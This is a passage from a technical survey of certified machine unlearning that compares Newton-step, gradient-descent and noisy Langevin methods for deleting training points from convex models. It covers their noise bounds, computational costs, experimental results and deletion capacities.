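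With the numbers above (λ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001), Sekhari and colleagues' constant gives noise of about 0.00005 per parameter, compared with 0.0097 for the passive method.

The developer needs the points to be deleted when the request arrives. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the person requesting deletion supplies them, and their title, *Remember What You Want to Forget*, refers to the paradox of using information to delete it. The developer also stores the Hessian, which is a summary of the training data. The certificate covers only the released model, so the developer has to protect the Hessian separately.

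### Adding the noise before training

Guo and colleagues, who published a year earlier, add the noise before training. The developer draws a random vector b, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and adds the term bᵀw to the total loss. This tilts the loss slightly in a random direction, and training finds the exact minimum of the tilted loss. When a deletion request arrives, the developer takes the Newton step and releases the result without adding more noise.

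The proof depends on the gradient residual u, which is the gradient of the tilted loss on the retained points, measured at the updated parameters. It is zero only if the step produced exactly the retrained model. Subtracting uᵀw from the loss would make this gradient zero, so the updated model is exactly what retraining would have produced with a tilt of b − u instead of b. If the distribution of b is wide compared with u, these two tilts are almost equally likely. An observer who does not know b then has little basis for telling whether the model came from unlearning or retraining.

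For one deletion, Guo and colleagues prove that

‖u‖ ≤ 4ML²/(λ²(n − 1)),

where L now caps the gradient of the data loss without the penalty. The total loss over n − 1 points curves upward by at least λ(n − 1), so dividing by this turns the gradient into a distance of at most 4ML²/(λ³(n − 1)²). That has the same form as the residual bound derived above, with a larger constant.

The choice of σ sets a budget for the gradient residual of σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this is a little less than a quarter of σ. Each deletion uses up some of the budget, and the developer has to retrain with a fresh b when it runs out. Guo and colleagues do not charge the worst-case bound for each deletion. They compute a tighter one from the actual data,

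‖u‖ ≤ M · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖,

where s is the Newton step, X is the table of retained data vectors, and ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector. In their tests on handwritten digits, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude higher than this one, so the same budget covered several orders of magnitude more deletions. Even the tighter bound remained far above the true residual.

Unlike "subtract, then add noise", this method puts the noise that protects a deleted person into the model before anyone requests deletion. The deletion step itself involves no randomness. The developer therefore has to choose σ before knowing how many requests will come.

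The noise also has a different shape. Sekhari and colleagues add noise of the same scale to every parameter. A tilt of b in the loss moves the minimum by roughly −H⁻¹b/n, which is large only in directions where the loss is flat. Moving in those directions raises the loss little, so for the same total displacement, noise in the loss should harm the model less than noise in the parameters.

Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound grows with m² when they delete m points in one step, but only with m when they delete the points one at a time and recompute the Hessian after each. For 100 points, the single step is about 100 times less accurate in the worst case but needs one new Hessian instead of 100.

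### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Guo and colleagues tested their method on four image and text datasets. In each test, they applied the Newton step only to a linear classifier, and for three of the datasets that classifier used features a neural network had extracted from the raw data.

| Dataset and task | Source of the features | Time to remove | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten 3s against 8s | None: raw pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
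| LSUN, ten kinds of scene in a million photos | Network trained on public images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, positive against negative film reviews | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, digits in photos of house numbers | Network trained with differential privacy (DP) | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

On LSUN, the ordinary model classified 88.6% of test photos correctly. A model with enough noise and regularisation to support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 classified 83.3% correctly. This loss of about five percentage points made it possible to delete 1% of the training set without retraining. On SST, where the ordinary model scored 89.0%, Guo and colleagues also found that a small loss of accuracy allowed a large number of removals.

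For LSUN and SST, the certificate covers only the data used to train the final classifier. The LSUN features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, and Guo and colleagues assume nobody will ask to have such public data removed. The Newton step does not protect people whose photos were among those images.

The SVHN test dealt with this problem by combining passive and active unlearning. The feature network was differentially private, so it needed no change after a deletion, and the Newton step handled the last layer. The total ε is the sum of the two parts' ε values. With support for ten removals at a total ε of about 0.1, the combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The time saving looks enormous because updating only the last layer is compared with retraining the whole network.

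Guo and colleagues also ranked the MNIST digits by the length of the Newton step needed to remove them. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the longest steps, and typical ones needed the shortest. An unusual record has few others like it in the data, so removing it changes the parameters more and uses up more of the budget.

In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021) compared Guo and colleagues' method with two others on logistic regression. One, which they call Fisher, takes a Newton step using the retained points' gradient and then adds noise shaped by the curvature. The other, DeltaGrad, stores every step of the original training and approximately replays the training without the deleted points. The six datasets had between 11,982 and 9.9 million training points and between 28 and 3,072 features.

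Before testing any unlearning method, they checked how much deletion changes a model. Deleting points at random hardly affected the accuracy of a retrained model, even when nearly half the data was removed. They therefore built a harder test that deleted points from only one class, starting with the longest data vectors. The largest requests removed 990,000 points from HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, and 78,436 from COVTYPE, a dataset of forest types. The choice of deletions matters when reading other work, because an unlearning method that does nothing would also look good on random ones.

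The speed of the Newton methods depended mostly on the number of features:

| Datasets | Features | Newton step, all deletions at once | Newton steps in eight batches | DeltaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVTYPE and HIGGS | 54 and 28 | Nearly 200 and 50 times as fast as retraining | Not given here | Slower than retraining |
| CIFAR2 (cats against ships) and EPSILON | 3,072 and 2,000 | 5 and 1.8 times as fast | 1.03 and 0.35 times as fast | 2.9 and 2.5 times as fast |

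On EPSILON, taking eight smaller steps, which is more accurate, took almost three times as long as retraining. These figures are for models without noise. With moderate noise, Guo and colleagues' method was still 20 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining on the two datasets with many features. Its error on test data was about 1.2%, measured as the difference between two accuracies divided by their sum. A model that would otherwise score 90% would lose about two percentage points.

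Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also found that error depends heavily on where the noise is added. At the highest noise setting on MNIST, the error was about 19% with noise in the training loss, 40% with Fisher's curvature-shaped noise and 79% with DeltaGrad's equal noise on every parameter. This fits the argument about flat directions. But the same setting does not give the three methods the same certificate, so we can't tell from these figures which method has the lowest error for a given ε.

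The benchmark measures "certifiability" by how close the unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted points is to the retrained model's. This is a much weaker test than an (ε, δ) certificate, which the benchmark does not measure despite the title.

Both sets of experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that the Newton step works for linear models with up to a few thousand features. But retraining such a model took at most a minute or two in Guo and colleagues' tests, so the Newton step saved little time unless deletion requests came often.

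### What the Hessian costs

The dependence on the number of features, d, comes from the Hessian, which has d × d entries. For a linear model, forming it from n points takes about nd² operations, roughly as many as d passes of gradient computation over the training set, since each pass takes about nd. With 28 features, this is much less computation than training requires, but with 3,072 it can be more.

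Inverting the Hessian takes about d³ operations by ordinary methods and about d^2.38 with the best theoretical algorithms. The memory needed to store it grows with d².

| Number of parameters d | Storage at 8 bytes per entry | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST pixels) | 5 megabytes | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 3,072 (small colour images) | 75 megabytes | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 million | 8 terabytes | 10¹⁸ |
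| 1 billion (VaultGemma's size) | 8 million terabytes | 10²⁷ |

The developer can compute the Hessian during training, before any deletion request arrives. In Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, a deletion then takes about md² operations to subtract the deleted points' Hessians, plus the inversion. Neither step takes longer as n grows, which is the method's main computational advantage over retraining on a large dataset. For the few models whose Hessian is diagonal, so that no parameter's slope depends on any other parameter, a deletion takes only on the order of d operations.

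Sekhari and colleagues calculate that retraining by stochastic gradient descent can still reach the same guaranteed accuracy on new data with less computation than unlearning. This happens whenever the larger of m⁵d² and m^(4+ω) exceeds λ⁴n²ε, where ω is the exponent for inverting a matrix. With n = 1,000,000 training points, d = 1,000 parameters, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, deleting m = 3 points is already enough. The rule leaves out constant factors, so the exact number means little, but unlearning loses its advantage quickly as m grows because m is raised to the fifth power. Retraining is only possible if the developer has kept the necessary data.

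### Taking several steps

A single Newton step can leave a large residual error if the deletion moves the minimum a long way. In the log-odds example, suppose 90 of the 100 people who said yes ask for deletion. The retrained model is 2.30 away from the original, and one step leaves an error of 1.31. Repeating the step, with the gradient and Hessian recomputed each time, reduces the error to 0.56, then 0.13, 0.008 and 0.00003. Once the estimate is close, each step roughly squares the error, so very high accuracy takes only one or two more steps than moderate accuracy.

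Plain Newton steps can also diverge. If 850 of the 900 people who said no ask for deletion instead, the best w rises from −2.20 to 0.69. The first step overshoots to 4.1, where the curve is almost flat, the second goes to −15.7, and later steps overshoot even more. The method needs some way to limit its steps when it is far from the minimum.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, supply this restraint and prove that the steps converge however far apart the two minima are. Their theory covers linear models whose loss has a third derivative no larger than a constant κ times its second. For squared error κ is 0, and for logistic regression it is 1. With a quadratic penalty of strength μ, each step is

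w_next = w − (H_w + (κg + μ)·B)⁻¹ · ∇F(w),

where H_w is the Hessian of the data loss on the retain set at the current w, ∇F(w) is the gradient of the retained loss including the penalty, and g is the length of that gradient. The matrix B is the sum of aaᵀ over the retained data vectors a, and it records how strongly the data vary in each direction. Far from the minimum g is large, so the term κgB dominates and keeps the step short. As the model approaches the minimum, g shrinks to zero and the steps become ordinary Newton steps.

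The number of steps needed to come within a distance τ of the retrained model is of the order of

κ·√(γπ/μ) + ln(γπ/(μτ)),

where γ is the fraction of the data to delete and π is the size of the average gradient on the forget set, penalty included, at the trained model. The first term is the cost of getting near the minimum, and it does not depend on τ. The target accuracy enters only through the logarithm, so making τ a thousand times smaller adds about 7 to the expression. Since the noise is proportional to τ, a developer can reduce it a thousandfold for a few more passes over the retained data.

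The count also depends on how well the model fits the points to be deleted. Doikov and Koloskova interpret π as a prediction error on the forget set, and they bound the distance between the trained and retrained models by γ/μ times the same error measured at the retrained model. Points that the retrained model predicts well are therefore easy to delete, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that typical digits are easier to remove than unusual ones. The prediction error also depends on the actual deletion request, unlike the worst-case constant L that it replaces.

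After the last step, the developer adds Gaussian noise with covariance σ²B⁻¹. This puts more noise in directions where the data vary little and less where they vary a lot, because a small parameter error there would change many predictions. The shape of the noise reveals nothing about the forget set, since B depends only on the retained data and is the same in the reference run. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, Doikov and Koloskova's more conservative formula sets σ to about 20 times the residual, compared with 9.7 times under the standard formula. A single extra step can easily make up for this factor of two.

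Besides the certificate, they require the unlearned model to be close to the retrained one on average, which rules out a useless unlearner that always returns the same model.

With a quadratic penalty, the number of gradient descent steps also grows only with the logarithm of the target accuracy, but that logarithm is multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the data and the weakness of the penalty. The logarithm in the Newton count has no such factor. Doikov and Koloskova conclude that their rate does not depend on the size of the data. However, they measure the penalty's strength μ relative to B. For an ordinary penalty on the length of w, larger data vectors make μ smaller, so the rate still depends somewhat on the data through μ, which appears under a square root or a logarithm.

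Each of their steps requires another pass over the retained data to compute a new Hessian, and another d × d system to solve. The method therefore loses the main advantage of Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, which lets the developer discard the training set. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't compare the method's running time with that of retraining on real data.

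## Active unlearning by gradient steps on the retained data

A developer who still has the retained data can move toward the retrained model by ordinary gradient descent, which needs no Hessian. Neel and colleagues call this Descent-to-Delete. For a single request, the unlearner

1. starts from the trained parameters w_S;
2. takes I gradient steps on the retained loss, each of which replaces w with w − η·∇F_R(w), where η is the step size;
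3. adds Gaussian noise to every parameter once and releases the result.

The steps use only the retained points, so the unlearner has to know which points to leave out. Each step reads every retained point once and takes about nd operations. The memory needed grows in proportion to d. For a million parameters, the gradient takes 8 megabytes, while the Hessian would take 8 terabytes.

### How quickly the steps close the gap

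In a quadratic bowl, the slope at distance D from the minimum is hD in a direction with curvature h. A gradient step therefore multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 1 − ηh. Every curvature lies between λ and β. A small η makes slow progress in the flattest direction, and a large one overshoots in the steepest. The best compromise makes the two equally bad, so that 1 − ηλ = ηβ − 1. This gives η = 2/(β + λ), and each step then shrinks the distance to w_R at least by the factor

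γ = (β − λ)/(β + λ) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = β/λ.

The condition number κ measures how unevenly the bowl curves. The same factor holds for losses that are not quadratic, because the gradient at w is the average Hessian between w and w_R multiplied by w − w_R, and the curvature of that average also lies between λ and β.

The stability bound limits the starting distance to mL/(nλ), so after I steps

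‖w_I − w_R‖ ≤ γ^I · mL/(nλ).

In the reference run the model starts at w_R, where the gradient is zero, so the steps leave it there. The residual above is therefore the sensitivity. Write c for the multiplier √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is about 9.7 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The noise is then σ = c·γ^I·mL/(nλ), or γ^I times the passive noise σ₀. Solving for I gives the number of steps needed to bring the noise down to a chosen σ:

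I = ln(σ₀/σ) / ln(1/γ), which is at most (κ/2)·ln(σ₀/σ).

The table applies this to the earlier example of ten deletions from 100,000 points with L = 1. It assumes logistic regression on data vectors of length at most 1, for which β = ¼ + λ.

| λ | κ | Passive noise | Steps to cut the noise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.0097 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 2,501 | 9.7 | about 8,640 |

At λ = 0.0001 gradient descent is slow but works, whereas the worst-case bound for a single Newton step was useless there. The gradient bound doesn't contain M and never exceeds the passive one. But where the Newton estimate is good, gradient descent needs more passes over the data than a Newton step does. In the log-odds example with ten deletions, using a step size of 4, which cannot overshoot, it takes eight gradient steps to get as close to the retrained model as one Newton step does.

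If the loss is convex but has no positive λ, Neel and colleagues add a penalty. A larger penalty reduces the noise but worsens the fit, so they balance the two by setting λ in proportion to (√d/(εnI))^(2/5). The resulting error in the loss shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes almost six times as many steps.

A variant of this method is designed for models with many parameters. The developer splits a random resample of the data into parts, trains a model on each and averages the models' parameters. After a deletion, only the models trained on the affected parts need gradient steps. Each part is small, so the same amount of computation allows more steps.

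### From passive unlearning to retraining

With I = 0, the unlearner returns w_S plus noise of cmL/(nλ), which is output perturbation. As I grows, the noise tends to zero and the output tends to the retrained model. The value of I therefore sets where the unlearner falls between passive unlearning and retraining, which agrees with the definition by Heinzler and colleagues. Neel and colleagues' noise formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ^I), which is infinite at I = 0. That factor is needed for an unlimited sequence of requests, but not for a single one.

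Unlearning takes fewer steps than retraining because it starts closer to the minimum. A slope can't exceed L, so every starting point is within L/λ of the minimum. The trained model is within mL/(nλ), a bound smaller by a factor of n/m. Since every step shrinks the distance by a factor of γ, starting from the trained model saves ln(n/m)/ln(1/γ) steps, or about 16 in the example with λ = 0.1.

Retraining needs no noise, though, so it can stop earlier and still be as accurate as the noisy unlearned model. The noise vector is about c√d times as long as the residual. For a model with 784 parameters, one per MNIST pixel, that is about 270 times, which saves retraining nine or ten steps. By these bounds, unlearning takes 12 steps and retraining to the same accuracy takes 19. With more than about a million parameters, retraining would take fewer steps than unlearning.

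Neel and colleagues' step count for one deletion has the same form. Ignoring constants, retraining takes I + log(εn/√d) steps and unlearning takes I. The saving is a fixed number of steps, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the developer asks for more accuracy.

### Adding the noise before the steps

A developer can also reverse the order by adding the full passive noise to w_S first and then taking gradient steps on the retained data R to repair the model. The certificate holds once the noise is added, and the later steps can't weaken it because they use only the noisy model and R, which is the same in both runs.

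With full gradients, the proven distance to the retrained model is the same whether the noise is added before or after the gradient steps, because the steps also shrink early noise by a factor of γ^I. In practice, adding the noise first may work better. Noise added at the end must be large enough for the worst-case γ, even if the actual loss curves more steeply, whereas early noise shrinks at the rate set by the actual loss. Adding the noise first also lets the developer stop at any time with a valid certificate.

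### Adding noise at every step

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, spread the noise over the whole process. Training itself uses noisy gradient steps,

w_next = w − η·∇F_S(w) + √(2ησ²)·(a fresh standard Gaussian draw),

followed by a projection that keeps the parameters within a fixed ball. After a request, the developer continues with the same kind of step on the updated data. In this method's formal definition, a deletion swaps the record for some other record, so n stays the same.

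The simplest way to see why this works is to follow two runs that start a distance D₀ apart, one from w_S and one from w_R. Both now take the same kind of step on the same retained data. Each step shrinks the gap by γ and adds a new dose of noise, which hides part of what is left. Someone who sees only the final model faces all the doses together. Researchers in DP call this amplification by iteration. Earlier doses count for less, because the later steps have shrunk them as well. When training is deterministic, a theorem by Benarroch and colleagues implies that K steps need a dose with standard deviation

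s = c·γ^K·D₀ / √(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2(K−1))).

With γ = 0.9, D₀ = 1 and 20 steps, s is about 0.52, compared with 9.7 for passive noise. What survives of the doses adds up to about 1.2, the same as a single dose at the end would require, so spreading the noise doesn't reduce the proven total in this simple case. The benefit is again that later steps repair the damage from earlier doses at the real rate. This matters most when the loss is convex but has no known λ. The proof must then take γ = 1, which makes the total noise as large as for a passive method, but the steps still pull the model back toward the minimum in every direction where the loss curves.

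Chien and colleagues also count the noise from training. They measure the gap between the two distributions of models by Rényi divergence of order q. For strongly convex losses, the gap before any unlearning step is at most

ε₀ = 4q·m²L²/(λσ²n²),

and with a step size of 1/β their theorem allows a bound of ε₀·e^(−K/(qκ)) after K steps. They call this decline "privacy recuperation". The starting gap falls with the square of n, whereas the gap from a fresh starting point to the retrained model doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The advantage over retraining is therefore largest for large datasets. The theory extends to losses with many dips, but with constants too loose to use. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), a companion paper, extends the approach to small batches of data for convex losses.

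This method is perhaps best described as a mixture of passive and active unlearning, in which training noise hides part of the deleted data's influence and the unlearning steps remove some of the rest. If ε₀ already meets the target, the developer takes no steps, and the method is simply DP training used as passive unlearning. Otherwise the steps move the model toward the retrained one, which makes the method active. But, like passive noise at training time, it makes the model less accurate from the start. Heinzler and colleagues' definition excludes it, because training is random and later gradient steps transform the earlier noise.

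Chien and colleagues compared this method with Descent-to-Delete on logistic regression, using MNIST digits and image features from CIFAR-10. With a single noisy step for one deletion, it was more accurate than Descent-to-Delete at every ε from 0.1 to 5, even though they let Descent-to-Delete keep a noise-free internal copy. It was also about as accurate as retraining.

For 100 deletions at ε = 1, the new method needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete when the developer handled requests in groups of 20. In groups of five, it could need more steps than Descent-to-Delete, because the proof loses some precision each time it links one request to the next. Deleting all 100 at once took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. That comparison probably overstates unlearning's advantage, since training started from parameters near 1,000, far from the minimum.

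### Starting from the trained model when the deleted data are unusual

The methods so far fix the number of steps and derive the noise. In *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) start instead from α, the extra loss on the retained data that the developer will accept. Training and unlearning each run until the squared distance to their minimum is at most αε/(4βd), and the unlearner then adds Gaussian noise with variance α/(2βd) to each parameter. The two possible centres are then at most √(αε/(βd)) apart. The Rényi divergence of order q between two Gaussians with equal variance is q times the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance, which here is at most qε.

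Any optimiser that can reach the required precision will do, and the loss needs only a unique minimum, so the result also covers some non-convex problems such as principal component analysis. With gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, unlearning takes of the order of

nd · ln(1 + (d/(αε))·(mL/n)²)

operations, leaving out the dependence on λ and β. Because m appears inside the logarithm, each further pass over the data multiplies the number of deletions the developer can afford by a constant factor.

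The bound assumes that the gradient of the loss on any single point has norm at most L. Some common losses, such as squared error without a limit on the parameters, don't satisfy this. If someone mistypes one of 10,000 numbers as a billion, the mean moves by about 100,000. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single record can put the trained model arbitrarily far from the retrained one, so starting from the trained model can be slower than starting from scratch. An attacker could exploit this by submitting records that take a lot of computation to delete.

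Their remedy is to train in a way that limits the effect of outliers. At each training step, and separately for each parameter, the developer sorts the n gradient values, drops the m largest and m smallest, and averages the rest. Unlearning then proceeds as before, but from this more robust starting point. Its cost becomes

nd · ln(1 + (d/(αε))·(m/n)·E),

where E is the average squared length of the retained points' gradients at w_R. It is small when the retrained model fits each retained point well. Nothing in this expression depends on the deleted data, however strange they are.

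The guarantee requires m to be at most n/3 and at most 12n/(5(κ − 1)). The first limit is stricter when κ = 3.5, but when κ = 2,501 and n = 100,000, the second allows only 96 deletions. The developer must also choose m before training and use the trimmed procedure for everyone, even if the data contain no outliers.

In a linear regression test with 1,000 synthetic points, Allouah and colleagues shifted the labels of one, 100 or 450 points and then deleted those points. Unlearning took up to ten times as many steps when it started from an ordinary trained model as when it started from the robust one.

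### When retraining takes no more computation

Full gradients take a lot of computation on large datasets, so developers usually estimate them from a few random points at a time. In *When to Forget?*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) compare how many single-point gradients the best possible unlearner and the best possible retraining need on the hardest losses with given L and λ. The unlearner starts from the exact w_S and can sample only retained points.

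Let e be the target error, the amount by which the expected loss on the retained data may exceed its minimum, and let e₀ = L²/(8λ). Retraining takes a number of gradients proportional to e₀/e. Let r = m/(n − m), the number of deleted points per retained point. They find three regimes. The last column uses the running example (ten deletions from 100,000 points, λ = 0.1, c = 9.7) with 100 parameters, and sets the unknown constants in the second and third rows to 1.

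| Regime | Condition on the target error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone is enough, with no gradients | e ≥ r(r + c√d)·e₀ | e above 0.012 |
| Unlearning takes fewer gradients than retraining | e well above r²(1 + dc²)·e₀ | e well above 0.00012 |
| Unlearning takes at least a constant fraction of the gradients for retraining | e below a constant times r²(1 + c²)·e₀ | e below 0.0000012 |

The first row is passive unlearning, where the developer can tolerate that much error and gradient steps are unnecessary. For the second row, Van Waerebeke and colleagues add the noise first and then repair the model with gradient steps on the retained data. The ratio of gradients needed for unlearning to gradients needed for retraining is at most of the order of r²(1 + dc²)·e₀/e. Deleting a tenth as many points makes this bound about a hundred times smaller.

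The third row is an impossibility result. For any fixed fraction of deleted data, unlearning loses its advantage as e approaches zero, however weak the certificate. Close to the minimum, most of the error comes from the randomness of the sampled gradients. Only more samples can average this error out, and a good starting point doesn't reduce it. The proof constructs pairs of problems that have the same trained model but retrained models far apart, so an unlearner must sample many retained points to distinguish the two problems.

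The second and third conditions differ by a factor of up to d, and nobody has yet closed this gap. Regehr and colleagues also leave open what the best achievable accuracy is under explicit limits on computation or storage.

A common target for e is about e₀/n, since the error from a finite sample is often that size. With c near 1, unlearning is then worthwhile for up to roughly √(n/d) deletions, or about 30 in the example. With the stricter c = 9.7, the limit falls to three.

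The impossibility result doesn't cover methods that use the deleted points' gradients. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, built one. For a random retained point z and a random deleted point u, each step follows

∇f(w, z) − ∇f(w_S, z) − r·∇f(w_S, u).

The last two terms cancel on average, because the gradients of all the training points sum to zero at w_S. The average step therefore follows the gradient of the retained loss, and the iterates settle at w_R. Many uncertified methods instead increase the loss on the forget set, and they generally would not stay at w_R if they reached it. The subtraction also removes most of the randomness, since near w_S the first two terms almost cancel for every z, and the third is small because r is small.

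Noise comes at the end. Up to logarithmic factors, the ratio to retraining is at most of the order of

κ³·(1 + dc²·ln(1/δ))·r².

The expression no longer contains the target error, so the advantage does not disappear at high accuracy. In the running example, the expression is about 0.05. But κ is cubed, so for κ = 2,501 the bound does not guarantee any saving.

Van Waerebeke and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression for handwritten digits, deleting a random 0.1% to 10% of the data. Given as much computation as ten passes of retraining, it had a lower error than either retraining or adding noise first at every deletion size. At 0.1%, the error was nearly a hundred times lower. The certificate was weak, with c = 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 5 at δ = 0.00001.

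They also set the noise from measured sensitivities, because the proven bounds were impractical to compute. The 2025 experiments also set the noise from a measurement, the distance between w_S and w_R. A developer who has not retrained doesn't know that distance, so these tests show how quickly the methods converge but not how much noise a usable certificate would need.

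## Noise and accuracy of the two families compared with retraining

The noise formulas for the passive method, the Newton step and gradient steps use the same constants, so they can be compared on one problem. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 parameters on 10,000 points and wants to cover ten deletions. Let L = M = β = 1, where β describes the whole loss including any penalty, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The noise on each parameter is then about 9.7 times the distance it has to hide.

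| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the distance a passive method must hide | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Passive noise σ | 0.097 | 0.97 |
| Bound on the Newton residual | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Newton noise σ | 0.0048 | 4.8 |
| Gradient steps that cut the passive noise twentyfold | 15 | 150 |

At λ = 0.1, one Newton step and 15 gradient steps reduce the noise equally. The gradient steps take about 7.5 million operations. The Newton step takes about 150,000 at deletion time, plus about 25 million beforehand to compute the Hessian. Retraining by gradient descent, starting at a distance of L/λ = 10 from w_R, takes 29 steps to get as close to w_R as the noisy models are, so gradient unlearning takes roughly half the computation of retraining.

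Noise of this kind raises the expected loss on new data by at most βdσ²/2. At λ = 0.1, this bound is 0.23 for the passive method and 0.0006 for the Newton step. For comparison, a classifier that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question has a logistic loss of 0.69. By Sekhari and colleagues' bound, the noise-free model's expected loss before any deletion is at most 0.004 above the lowest achievable. The passive noise could therefore raise the loss far more than the limited size of the dataset does, while the Newton noise would have little effect.

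At λ = 0.01 the order reverses, and the Newton certificate needs five times as much noise as the passive one. The developer would therefore get a better certified model by skipping the Newton step. Gradient steps still help, but the same reduction takes ten times as many.

### Where the Newton certificate stops helping

The two bounds are equal when m²L²M/(2n²λ³) = mL/(nλ), which gives

λ = √(mLM/(2n)).

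In the example, the crossover is about 0.022. With Sekhari and colleagues' published constants, which are looser for both distances, it is about 0.032. The crossover grows with the square root of m, so covering 1,000 deletions instead of ten raises it from about 0.022 to 0.22.

A λ of 0.01 is an ordinary choice. For a convex loss with no curvature of its own, Sekhari and colleagues give λ = L/(B√n) as the penalty to use when nobody will request deletion, where B is an upper bound on the length of the best parameter vector. Here, that penalty is exactly 0.01 when B = 1. Both this penalty and the crossover shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so more data doesn't change which method needs less noise. At this penalty, the Newton method's worst-case certificate needs less noise than the passive one only if m is below 2L/(MB²), which here means a single deletion.

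Sekhari and colleagues therefore use a heavier penalty when they expect deletions. Their formula gives λ ≈ 0.083 for the example, and at that value the Newton step reduces the noise about fourteenfold. But the heavier penalty can raise the expected loss by up to about 0.04, compared with 0.005 at λ = 0.01, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

All these distances are upper bounds on the actual errors. Below the crossover, a Newton step may still bring the model much closer to the retrained model, as it did in the log-odds example, but the bounds with these constants don't guarantee it.

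### How many points a method can delete

For an (ε, δ)-unlearning pair, Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity formally as

max { m : E[ max over |U| ≤ m of F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F* ] ≤ 0.01 },

where F is the expected loss on new data and F* is the lowest achievable value of F. The difference F − F* is the excess risk. The expectation averages over random training sets and the algorithms' own randomness. The inner maximum assumes that an adversary sees the training set and chooses the most damaging forget set. Huang and Canonne replace the limit of 0.01 with a general target α.

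Retraining can also handle only a limited number of deletions, because deletions can make the remaining data unrepresentative. Suppose a model with squared-error loss estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 10,000 flips, 5,000 of which came up heads. Deleting 1,667 heads moves the retrained estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the excess risk to 0.01. If that is the most excess risk allowed, retraining can handle the deletion of about a sixth of the data. Sekhari and colleagues prove that on some problems no unlearner, even one with access to all the retained data, can handle the deletion of more than a fixed fraction of the dataset.

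The known capacities for the two families, leaving out constants, are:

| Setting | Deletion capacity |
|---|---|
| No side information, convex loss | nεα/√(d·ln(1/δ)) |
| No side information, strongly convex loss | nε√α/√(d·ln(1/δ)) |
| Newton step with a stored Hessian, α fixed at 0.01 | at least n√ε/(d·ln(1/δ))^(1/4) |

The first two are Huang and Canonne's tight bounds, which DP training achieves. Sekhari and colleagues prove the third, which is only a lower bound on what the Newton method can do.

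The powers of d differ because the residual scales differently with m/n in the two families. Noise displaces the model by about σ√d. For a passive method, σ is proportional to m/n, so m must scale as n/√d to keep the displacement constant. For a Newton step, σ is proportional to (m/n)², so m only has to scale as n/d^(1/4). If a model grows from 100 parameters to a million, the capacity without side information falls by a factor of 100, while the capacity guaranteed for the Newton step falls by a factor of ten.

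For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the Newton guarantee's deletion capacity falls faster than that of DP training as α shrinks, which fixing α at 0.01 hides. The heavier penalty reduces accuracy, and solving Sekhari and colleagues' error bound for m gives a capacity proportional to α², compared with α for DP training. With all constants set to 1, the Newton guarantee is larger only if d·ln(1/δ) exceeds ε²/α⁴. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this takes about 220 parameters for α = 0.1 and about 2.2 million for α = 0.01. The Newton method may well do better than its guarantee, but the n/d^(1/4) result alone doesn't show that it beats passive noise on a small model with a strict accuracy target.

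### What side information buys

Huang and Canonne's limit applies even to an unlearning algorithm that receives the forget set, if its only other input is the trained model, because training discards information that may be needed for deletion.

For example, the datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5. Deleting the 9 should give 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, but an unlearner given only the median and the deleted value has no way to distinguish the two, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.75 for one of them. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use this kind of ambiguity to prove limits on how closely an unlearner given only the model and the forget set can match retraining for several standard learning algorithms. They also prove that where such an unlearner succeeds for arbitrary requests, the model must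 have memorised a certain amount about its training data, so a model designed for easy deletion may have to retain more about people than an ordinary one.

The stored Hessian supplies some of the missing information, namely how strongly the retained points constrain the parameters. In the worked example it has 2,500 entries, while the dataset has about 500,000 numbers. The Hessian becomes larger than the dataset once a model has more parameters than training points, because d² then exceeds nd.

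Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, study how much an unlearner has to store. In the main task they consider, which is simpler than training a model, the algorithm must determine whether any rule in a given class fits all the labelled points that remain after some deletions.

One such class is the set of cut-off rules, which label every number above some threshold positive and every number below it negative. If people only add data, the developer needs to store just two points, the largest negative and the smallest positive. If people can also delete data, they may delete those two points, and the answer then depends on points the developer did not store. Ghazi and colleagues showed in 2023 that handling deletions for this class takes storage proportional to n. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove such limits by encoding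 a long string in the dataset and finding deletion requests whose answers reveal it, which means the stored information must be about as long as the string.

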